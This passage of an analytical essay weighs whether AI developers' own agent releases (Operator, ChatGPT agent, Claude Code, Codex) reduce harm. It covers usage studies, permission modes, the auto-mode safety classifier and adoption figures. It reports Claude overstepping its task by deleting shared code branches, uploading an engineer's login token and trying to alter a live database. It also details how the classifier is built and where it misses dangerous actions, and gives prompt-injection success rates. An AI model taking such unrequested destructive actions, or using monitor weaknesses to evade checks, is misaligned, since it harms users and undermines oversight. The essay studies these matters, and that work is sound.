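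ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, three members of the team explained why they combined the two tools. A colleague had analysed what people were typing into Operator and found many requests that began with research, such as looking into a trip and then booking it. Deep Research users kept asking for access to sites that required a subscription, which Operator could already use. OpenAI clearly learned from releasing these tools, but the lesson was about what customers wanted.

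The team expected to learn about safety mostly after the release. Isa Fulford pointed out that Deep Research could only read, whereas the new agent could complete a task and still do harm along the way, for example by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user liked one. She said OpenAI would surely uncover new problems after the release. Casey Chu compared the agent's monitor to antivirus software and said OpenAI could update the monitor quickly whenever it discovered a new attack.

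Altman also cited iterative deployment. According to PC Gamer, he said that OpenAI would "warn users heavily" and let them take actions carefully if they wanted to, because the company "can't anticipate everything". He advised giving the agent only the access it needed. This approach leaves much of the caution to users, and may also leave them to discover problems. A user will complain if an agent buys the wrong shoes, but may never find out if it sends the contents of their inbox to an attacker. In that case, OpenAI learns of the problem only if its monitor detected it.

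By 2026, developers were trying to reach more users and take on more of those users' work. In March, Anthropic let Claude control subscribers' Macs and advised them to keep it away from sensitive data, nearly the same advice it had given programmers 17 months earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* describes OpenAI combining its ChatGPT and Codex teams and bringing Codex's abilities into ChatGPT Work while trying to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI also planned Astra, a model meant to behave more like a permanent digital colleague than a chatbot, according to the same article. In September, Meta launched Muse and called it the first personal agent "built for everyone" in the title of its launch post, which is cited in *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on human control of agents.

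Muse is the closest example of a developer justifying a release by pointing to outsiders, since Meta's Friedman presented it as a safer and easier OpenClaw. But OpenClaw already existed by then, so he did not need to predict what outsiders would do if Meta held back.

The launch documents for computer use, Operator and Claude Code contain no such argument, and neither does the long interview with the ChatGPT agent team. Anthropic did warn about letting the least cautious catch up, but it was discussing slowing down whole models, not holding back agent features. The argument would have been awkward for either company to make about agents, because the outsiders were its customers. On the day OpenAI launched Operator, it announced that it would soon sell them the model behind it, so it could hardly have presented Operator as a way to keep agents out of less careful hands.

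### Commercial reasons for the timing

One objection is that the companies released agents when they did to make money, and gave learning as a reason afterwards. The Decoder reported in November 2024 that Altman saw agents as the next phase of growth in AI. Anthropic and Microsoft had already launched theirs, and Google was preparing one for its Chrome browser. According to The Information, Altman predicted in January 2025 that the first agents would join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies".

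Competition explains the timing of the releases better than the safety arguments do. The principle of releasing early and in steps doesn't explain why a release came in a particular month. Anthropic's argument about safety levels sets a deadline, but Anthropic could have released computer use several months later and still met it. There were three major releases between October 2024 and February 2025, which suggests that the companies were watching each other.

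The objection doesn't explain everything. OpenAI reportedly delayed an important product, then launched it in a form that refused to make bank transfers and turned down many harmless requests. A company that cared only about sales might have been less strict. But a scandal over a stolen credit card would also have hurt sales, so caution often serves commercial interests.

The companies could have made their sincerity easier to judge by saying in advance what they hoped to learn and what result would make them stop. OpenAI wrote that it would offer Operator to more people once it was confident in its safety and usability at scale, but it didn't say what would make it confident. Without such a standard, a company can claim to have learned something whatever happens. If few attacks succeed, it can say the release went well, and if many do, it can say it discovered a problem while the stakes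 were low.

A company with a commercial motive can still be right that it needs to release an agent to learn from it. But the motive means the argument needs evidence beyond the company's word, and the usual evidence is data that only the company has. When a release is commercial, how much the company learns also depends on sales. ChatGPT agent missed some of OpenAI's internal goals for how many people would use it, so OpenAI had fewer users to learn from than it had planned.

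### Anthropic's study of its users

In February 2026, a year after it released Claude Code, Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy that remains the most detailed account of what a developer learned from releasing an agent. The study used two datasets, which gave very different views.

| | Claude Code | Agents that customers built through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 500,000 interactive sessions for some of the analyses | 998,481 tool calls |
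| What Anthropic could follow | Whole sessions, and how a user's habits changed over time | One action at a time, with the text surrounding it |
| What it measured | Length of runs, auto-approval, interruptions, Claude's questions | Apparent risk, autonomy, safeguards and reversibility |
| Main blind spot | Almost everything other than programming | How separate actions fitted together, and what happened outside the request |

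A tool call is a request by the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of an API customer's calls belong to the same session.

### How people supervised Claude Code

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand runs rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users had different habits, or because people returned from holiday to smaller, better-defined tasks.

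As users gained experience, they let Claude do more without asking. The share of sessions with full auto-approval rose gradually from about 20% to over 40%, though some of that rise may have been people discovering the setting. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users supervised Claude by watching it work and stepping in when something went wrong, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting make it less reassuring. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons. Experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder tasks, which need more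 input. The study therefore shows that people monitored the work, but it can't show whether they would notice an attack.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic had trained Claude to ask when a task was ambiguous, but acknowledged that Claude might be asking unnecessary questions or failing to stop at the right moments.

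Anthropic concluded from these results that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. It argued that such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are able to intervene. Many experienced users turn approvals off when they can, which supports the claim about friction. But Anthropic did not compare how much harm occurred with and without approvals, so the study does not show how much safety, if any, those users gave up.

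### What Anthropic could see of outsiders' agents

Anthropic had Claude assess each tool call in the API sample in context. By this estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

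These figures are some of the best evidence that outsiders' agents are not usually reckless, but they probably make human supervision look more common than it was. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For example, if an agent was moderating customers' messages, Claude could mistake one of them for an instruction from somebody in charge. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude could also miss safeguards outside the request, such as an employee who reviewed the agent's work later.

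People supervised agents less on harder tasks. They seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Making restaurant reservations scored low for autonomy, at three to four. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Routine checks that a system was running properly, which the agents called heartbeat checks, were one of the most autonomous groups, at 8.0. Some of these could have come from OpenClaw's heartbeat cycle, but programmers also use the word for ordinary server monitoring. The riskiest group involved hidden code for stealing access keys,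 though Anthropic thought many actions of this kind were security tests. Anthropic also could not confirm whether a trade that Claude ordered had gone through.

The 0.8% of sampled actions that were irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 actions, and the sample was only part of Anthropic's traffic. The averages also describe some kinds of agent better than others, because Anthropic sampled individual tool calls. An agent that edited files all day counted far more than one that booked a single table. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while a careless personal assistant on somebody's home computer would hardly affect the totals. The data also ended in early 2026, when OpenClaw had only just become popular.

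The study also can't show whether first-party agents are safer. Anthropic's post gives figures on safeguards and irreversible actions for the API, but no comparable figures for Claude Code. It doesn't count successful prompt injections, leaked files or lost money for either group. These were the "safety issues" that Anthropic said in 2024 it wanted to begin grappling with. In 2026 it mainly published data on how people behave with agents when nothing has gone badly wrong. All the data came from Anthropic's customers, so agents built on other models may be quite different.

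### The deployment overhang

Anthropic also concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The evidence that this gap exists is mixed.

The longest runs grew steadily, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust abilities the models already had. If the length of these runs had depended only on the model's ability, Anthropic would have expected a jump whenever it released a new model. Anthropic acknowledged that improvements to the product could also explain the steady growth.

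Anthropic also compared its results with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. About one in a thousand runs of Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes or longer. METR's figure is how long a person would need, while Anthropic measured how long Claude worked, and Claude may well do several hours of human work in 42 minutes. Anthropic explains this difference and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two measures, but its main text still concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Even if they do, users have good reason not to hand over tasks that Claude would fail half the time.

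The strongest evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More freedom went along with better results in this case, but Anthropic was also releasing new models and improving the product, which would explain both changes.

The idea is convenient for a company that sells agents, because it implies that customers should use them more. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, were promoting a similar story. The idea could still be true, but the commercial interest is a reason to want the same measurements from someone who doesn't sell agents.

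### How much of this required a first-party agent?

Anthropic could have learned a fair amount without selling Claude Code. The figures on safeguards, risk and irreversible actions came from API customers' agents, and the drop in interventions was among its own employees. Only the record of how ordinary users' habits change over hundreds of sessions required a public first-party agent. An API customer may have such a record for its own users, but Anthropic doesn't have it.

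The chance to learn from usage is a reason for a developer to release its own agent even if the displacement share is low, because users who would otherwise have done the work by hand generate as much data as users who switched from a third-party agent. But those who would have worked by hand also take on a new risk, so the lessons have to be useful enough to justify it. They are more likely to be useful if the developer shares them, as Anthropic did here, so that people building third-party agents can design for users who stop reading permission prompts.

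Developers could also learn more about outsiders' agents by linking API requests into sessions, and Anthropic called for research into ways of doing this while protecting customers' privacy. If that worked, Anthropic could study outsiders' agents about as closely as its own, which would weaken the case for releasing its own agent to learn from it. In the meantime, it has continued to learn mostly from its own product. A later Anthropic study examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

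## Do developers' own agents set the defaults and norms?

People who think a developer's release matters more than anything outsiders build often say that the developer sets the defaults and the norms. These are separate claims. A default is what an agent does for people who never open the settings, while a norm is what users, employers and other companies come to expect of any agent. Anthropic completely controls the defaults in Claude Code, but the norm depends on what everyone else does.

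### From asking every time to never asking

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before every edit and command by default. By November 2026 it had six permission modes, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Mode | What happens when Claude wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | Claude can edit files in the project, but Claude Code asks about most other actions |
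| Plan | Claude reads and proposes changes, but edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Claude can do nearly anything without a check |

A sandbox works separately from these modes and can limit even an action that needs no approval.

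Anthropic discourages the use of bypass mode, though many people use it anyway. The option that starts it is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Claude Code shows a warning the first time. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code won't run in this mode with administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated machines.

### Why Anthropic built auto mode

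Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably for harmless actions, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic thought many had stopped paying close attention, and some had turned the prompts off. A sandbox was the safer way to avoid prompts, but users had to configure it for each new ability. Bypass mode took no effort but gave no protection, and The Decoder reports that many programmers ended up using it.

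Anthropic's staff had seen Claude misread an instruction and delete branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Claude had also uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to Claude taking more initiative than the user intended.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to bypass mode for long tasks. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". Claude lists the branches on the shared server and writes a command to delete those that match a pattern. Claude Code lets Claude read files and make ordinary edits inside the project without a check, but it sends this command to a classifier to check.

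The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it checks it again, reasoning in writing. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier should block the deletion. Claude then looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages that Claude has read. Anthropic left out the explanations because a plausible excuse might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It left out the web pages because attackers can plant instructions in them. Anthropic's probes check those pages separately.

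When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action.

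### Did the missing feature push people to something riskier?

Auto mode is a small example supporting the argument that withholding a feature drives people to a riskier substitute. Before March, Anthropic offered no convenient way to let Claude Code run unattended with some checks, so people who wanted this used bypass mode. But bypass mode also came from Anthropic, so the case shows what users do when the careful option is tiresome and provides little evidence about whether outsiders would have supplied a riskier one.

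Many users had taken the riskier option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so it can be stricter than manual mode for the users who wrote them.

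As a rough calculation, suppose users in bypass mode stop none of Claude's dangerous actions, users who see prompts stop all of them, and auto mode misses 17%. Moving everyone to auto mode would then reduce harm if more than 17% of sessions would otherwise have run in bypass mode. Anthropic's figure of 25% is above that threshold, even though assuming perfect review understates the benefit of auto mode.

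Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped the command in one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If ordinary users behave similarly, auto mode is safer for most people who leave the prompts on, as well as for those who used to skip them in bypass mode, so it hardly matters how many users come from bypass mode.

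The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than people protecting their own files. Users can be selective when they have something worth reading. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. But the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had made its safeguard less effective by asking about everything.

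Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, since people who choose auto mode may use Claude for different work.

It is less clear how many people switched from bypass mode to auto mode. Anthropic published the 25% figure in August, more than four months after auto mode launched, though not every customer had it at first. Anthropic gave no comparable figure from before the launch.

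Anthropic then made auto mode the default on individual and Team plans from 14 August. This was poorly suited to reaching bypass users, because people who had already chosen a different default kept it and were asked at most once whether to switch. The change automatically moved only people who had never changed the setting, most of whom had presumably been getting prompts. Whether it made them safer depends on how carefully they had been reading those prompts.

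Auto mode is also easier to justify than a new agent, because Anthropic only added a check to what Claude could already do in bypass mode. A developer that releases a new agent adds abilities along with the checks.

### Which safeguards spread?

The evidence that developers' agents set norms is thinner, partly because companies with the same problem often arrive at the same solution. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator asked users before completing a purchase, and many later agents ask too. But AutoGPT, an outsider's agent, was already asking users to authorise each command in 2023, unless they turned on its "continuous mode". OpenAI deserves more credit for the practice of asking only before consequential actions. Not every outsider adopted that practice, however. OpenClaw, which appeared ten months after Operator, left most such limits to the user.

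The practice of publishing agent safety tests has spread mainly among developers. OpenAI published a system card for Operator at launch, but the AI Agent Index found no published safety tests for outsiders' most autonomous agents. An outsider can add a confirmation step in an afternoon, but a good safety test takes time and money, and its results may put customers off.

Sandboxes did reach outsiders. OpenAI supplied one with Operator's model in March 2025, and OpenClaw Enterprise was using them by September 2026. OpenAI directly influenced OpenClaw Enterprise's design because it had started the project. But programmers used sandboxes long before AI agents existed, and any competent engineer might have thought of using one.

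The order of events is clearer for the use of a model to review an agent's actions. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and by July OpenAI's Codex had a similar mode called Auto-review. OpenClaw Enterprise also has a language model review what its agents do. The order is consistent with copying, but OpenAI may have had the idea independently, since its users presumably found permission prompts just as annoying.

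The clearest case of adoption is the Model Context Protocol, a common message format for connecting models to tools, because nobody would independently invent the same one in every detail. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI began to support it in March 2025. By July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs could attach the same browser tools to both Claude Code and Codex. But a shared protocol does more to make agents capable than to make them safe, since it also gives careless agents access to more tools. And Anthropic published the protocol three months before it released Claude Code, so a developer can spread a standard like this without selling an agent first.

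Arbitrary details are generally the best evidence of copying. A confirmation before payment is an obvious precaution, so the developers of two agents that have one may have added it independently. If another agent also returned control to the user after exactly three blocks in a row or 20 in total, its makers would very probably have looked at Claude Code. The file names and sentences that Meta's Muse shared with OpenClaw were evidence of this kind. In that case a developer copied an outsider, so influence can also run from outsiders to large companies.

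A developer can also enforce a norm on outsiders' agents directly, at least on a small scale. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks Claude from starting another agent, including a third-party one, with both its approvals and its isolation turned off. Outsiders who build on Claude Code's software kit also get a strict default. Since a recent version, these runs start in manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval, though the outsider can change this with a line or two of code.

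### Defaults can loosen too

If developers can make caution normal, they can also make less cautious settings normal. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, mainly for people who were already skipping prompts, and said it did not replace careful review of important systems. Within five months it was the default for most subscribers, and by November it was the default for interactive command-line sessions on every plan. The main exception was that sessions still started in manual mode for organisations with a configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

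Anthropic's tests are a good argument for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other apps too, but the figures it had published were only for Claude Code. Mistakes in other apps can be harder to reverse, since an office worker cannot take back an email sent to the wrong customer the way a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic said that it had used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, which is reassuring but does not show how well auto mode works in those other apps.

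Employers have accepted auto mode quickly. Garner Health, for example, made it the default for all 550 employees. By contrast, most organisations still banned platforms like OpenClaw by default, according to OpenClaw's own foundation. Companies that trust Anthropic apparently accept more autonomy in its products than they would in a hobbyist's project, which supports the view that a developer's release changes norms in a way an outsider's does not. But Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, and auto mode has checks that early versions of OpenClaw lacked.

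Another of those customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* cites its team's finding that about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it checks 25 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

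Claude Code's most permissive mode, bypass mode, has also become more permissive. It normally still asks before running a command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder, but Anthropic has since added a setting that removes this prompt. The setting's name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions", and the company tells people to use it only where losing everything would be acceptable. The original bypass option also came with clear warnings, and people still used it in a quarter of sessions.

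A permissive setting may also be reasonable with one model and reckless with another. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, ten times each, in July. An average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access, the Codex equivalent. Auto-review reduced the GPT-5.6 Sol rate to 5.83%, and auto mode reduced Claude's to zero. Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. Still, if programmers find that they can safely turn off permission prompts with Claude, they may do the same with a model that is far more vulnerable to prompt injection.

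### Claude Code without Claude

Some programmers use Claude Code with other companies' models. It has a setting for the address it sends requests to, intended partly for companies that route their traffic through a gateway. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered its models in Anthropic's API format since August 2025, so customers can use them in Claude Code by changing that address. Researchers have also run Qwen and GPT models in Claude Code, though it isn't always the best scaffold for them. In Koc and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra did better in Codex than in Claude Code.

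When Anthropic releases a scaffold, it competes with other developers but also supplies people who build on their models. These people get a working loop, permission prompts and a sandbox without having to write them. This may make their agents safer. In the AgentHazard tests, the older Qwen model behaved harmfully less often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. If a developer never released a scaffold, these users wouldn't get its precautions, although some of them might then not have had an agent at all.

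Auto mode doesn't transfer as easily. On the main cloud services, Anthropic supports it only for recent Claude models and starts sessions with any other model in manual mode. Someone who runs a rival's model in Claude Code therefore probably still has to choose between approving prompts all day and turning them off. Many of Anthropic's own users had already given up on those prompts.

### Can restraint become a norm?

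Microsoft is trying to set a norm of restraint. On 14 September 2026 it opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for its MAI models that ranks human control above a model's autonomy. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code will guide the development of models from 2027.

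Some of the rules described in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) would limit agents in specific ways. Under these rules, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide what it has done from human auditors. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past that point without new authorisation. It must give no authority to instructions it finds in web pages, files or messages from other AI systems. If it can finish a task only by seriously breaking the code, it must fail the task.

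These rules would apply to a model in any product, including an outsider's, so in principle they could reach further than Claude Code's defaults, which don't carry over to a new scaffold. An outsider could still get around some of them. For example, the stopping condition would achieve little if the scaffold automatically sent a new authorisation each time the model stopped, unless Microsoft trained the model to recognise automatic authorisations.

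The code also leaves out a large part of what Microsoft sells, including other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It would cover an MAI model included in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming product, but it does not cover the rest of the product. A customer who finds an MAI model too restrained could presumably choose another company's model from Microsoft's cloud service.

It is too early to know whether the code works, since Microsoft said in September that it was not yet using the code to train models. There is also no sign that other developers have followed it. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan to slow AI development, and that Altman hinted at a collaboration on safety between AI companies. Both spoke in the days before Microsoft published its draft, so their statements are not evidence that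 other developers followed it. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, also writes that rivals were already calling for a slowdown when the draft arrived.

If anything, Microsoft seems to have followed its rivals. It sets out a "chain of command" with the code at the top, then the policies of "operators", who build products on its models, and then users' preferences. OpenAI has used the phrase "chain of command" in its published rules for models since 2024, and Anthropic also calls such customers operators. Shared terms this arbitrary suggest copying. So developers do influence one another's rules, but Microsoft took a way of organising the rules from its competitors, and nobody has visibly adopted the restraint that it added.

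The companies also disagree about what a good norm would be. Two days after Microsoft published the draft, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called for "collective norms" on the documents that developers use to train models (*A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman 2026). He mainly criticized Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which treats the model's moral status as uncertain. He argued that training a model to think it might deserve rights could make it impossible to control. Anthropic is unlikely to accept Microsoft's code as a shared standard if that means conceding this argument.

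Customers may have more power to spread restraint than rival developers. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and to compare it with how the models behave. Rules such as the stopping condition are specific enough to test, so a buyer could demand the same rules from OpenAI or Anthropic. Other developers might then adopt them to win the contract, without needing an agreement with Microsoft. AI executives have said that a coordinated slowdown would need government consent because of antitrust law, and adopting rules at a customer's request would avoid that one obstacle.

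## Does a developer's release speed up adoption?

Another argument that holding back matters is that most people will use an agent only once a company they trust sells it, so a developer that holds back delays far more use than outsiders replace. The newsletter Every made an early version of this argument in *We Tried OpenAI's New Agent*, published the day OpenAI launched Operator. It noted that Anthropic had released computer use only through its API, and blamed this for the feature's fairly limited adoption. It argued that OpenAI had learned from ChatGPT that the form in which a company releases AI matters as much to adoption as the technology.

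Claude was also still bad at using a computer, so the form was not the only problem. Operator was better, but when Every's reviewers asked it for concert tickets, it succeeded with StubHub, one of OpenAI's partners, and failed without a partner because other sites blocked it. When they asked for a house cleaner, it didn't ask where they lived and tried to offer them one in Virginia, presumably near the data centre it was running in.

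### The agent that lost most of its users

OpenAI does not seem to have published a user count for Operator, but The Information reports that four million paying subscribers a week used its successor, ChatGPT agent, around its launch in July 2025. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT. A few months later, fewer than one million a week used the agent. OpenAI had wanted 10% of all ChatGPT's weekly users to use it, or 68 million of the 680 million, which is nearly twice the number of paying subscribers.

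The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* explains that people either did not know the agent existed or did not know what to use it for. It was also slow and unreliable, and it raised security concerns. OpenAI turned to more specialised agents, such as one that recommends products to shoppers.

ChatGPT agent had a famous brand and a huge audience, so its decline in use is strong evidence that a release does not create lasting demand by itself. It did get four million people to try an agent, and no outsider is reported to have done that by then. If OpenAI had held the agent back, it would mostly have delayed a few weeks of experimenting.

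### Codex before and after 2026

Codex went almost unnoticed for most of its first year. OpenAI released the command-line version in April 2025, two months after Claude Code came out. According to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI treated Codex as a research project and gave it far less money and publicity than ChatGPT. Codex worked badly on Windows, and programmers generally thought Claude was better at large, complicated jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code.

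In February 2026, OpenAI released a desktop app and a stronger model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The company added computer control in April and plug-ins for particular office jobs in June. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June about 20% of users were knowledge workers, who mostly wanted reports, spreadsheets and presentations. It also reports that the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

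The fastest growth came after 9 July. On that day, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Traffic over the next 48 hours was about double the previous peak, and OpenAI had to reduce how much text the model could take in at once. From then on, OpenAI counted users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together. That total covers weekly users, not paying seats, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The last figure in the table comes from 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

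| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI counted | Weekly users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Codex | About 600,000 | 虎嗅网 |
| 2 June | Codex | Over 5 million | OpenAI |
| 12 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 6 million | 董 |
| Mid-July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 8 million | 董 |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 10 million | The Next Web |
| Late August | Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | 20 million | 虎嗅网 |

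This is growth of more than thirtyfold in under eight months, in a product that had already been on sale for most of a year, so the release date explains very little of it. Better models, an easier app and being included in ChatGPT probably all helped, but OpenAI changed all three at once in July, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits that month, which encouraged people to try the agents. Some of those people may stop using them, as ChatGPT agent's users did.

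The growth still supports part of the claim about trusted companies, because an outsider can copy Codex's loop but cannot put an agent inside an app that hundreds of millions of people already use. Even so, the 10 million users of OpenAI's agents in July equaled only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. That total was over 900 million, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026).

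A developer can also release an agent but keep it from most of its customers. OpenAI now has an always-on assistant called Dots. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but only those on the Pro plan can exchange text messages with Dots.

### Claude Code and GitHub

Anthropic does not seem to have published a user count for Claude Code. If Codex's 600,000 users were less than a quarter of Claude Code's, then Claude Code had more than 2.4 million early in 2026. Revenue gives a better idea of how fast it grew. 虎嗅网 puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $2.5 billion in February, over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion by June. Annualised figures assume that the current rate lasts for a year.

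Growth then slowed. In the four weeks to 10 August, the tracking company TickerTrends measured growth of 5.2% for Claude Code and 20.8% for Codex. 虎嗅网's explanation is that most of the programmers who were easy to persuade were already using Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so it clearly fared better than ChatGPT agent. The paper also reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. It does not give the share itself, which could have risen from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 45%, and it does not separate first-party agents from third-party ones.

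### How many users would have gone to outsiders?

Nobody seems to have published a split of agent traffic between first-party and third-party products, and the growth on GitHub is no substitute for one. Even a perfect count of current users would not show what they would have done without first-party products. For example, a programmer who first used an agent in 2026 might have started with Cursor, a third-party programming tool, if Claude Code had not existed. With some guesswork, the figures can still narrow down the displacement share.

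Probably only a small share of Operator's users came from tools built by outsiders. Outsiders had been able to build on Claude's computer use for three months, but Every reported that few people had adopted it.

ChatGPT agent had four million users at first and fewer than one million after a few months. If everyone keen enough to seek out a third-party agent would also have kept using OpenAI's, then fewer than about 25% of users at launch would otherwise have used a third-party agent. At 25%, the release would have reduced harm only if third-party agents were more than four times as risky as OpenAI's.

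This ceiling is unreliable. Some people presumably left because ChatGPT agent was slow, and they may have been the people who would have looked for something better. The ceiling also counts everyone equally, although a person who tried the agent for an afternoon took on much less risk than one who used it every week. The displacement share among regular users, who matter most, could have been almost anything.

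The displacement share may have been much higher for coding agents, because programmers had plenty of third-party agents to choose from. Roughly 80% of Codex's users in June were programmers. If all of them would otherwise have used a third-party agent, and none of the knowledge workers would, the share would be 80%. But many of the programmers would surely have chosen Claude Code, which is another AI developer's first-party agent.

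The rule that the displacement share must exceed 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times as risky third-party agents are, assumes that everyone who would not have used a third-party agent would have worked by hand and taken no risk. But someone who would otherwise have used Claude Code takes on roughly the same risk with Codex. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of Codex's users would have used third-party agents, 40% would have used Claude Code, and 20% would have used no agent. Releasing Codex then reduces harm if 0.4*k* + 0.4 is greater than 1, so *k* must be above 1.5. If Claude Code did not exist and its 40% would have worked by hand, *k* would have to be above 2.5.

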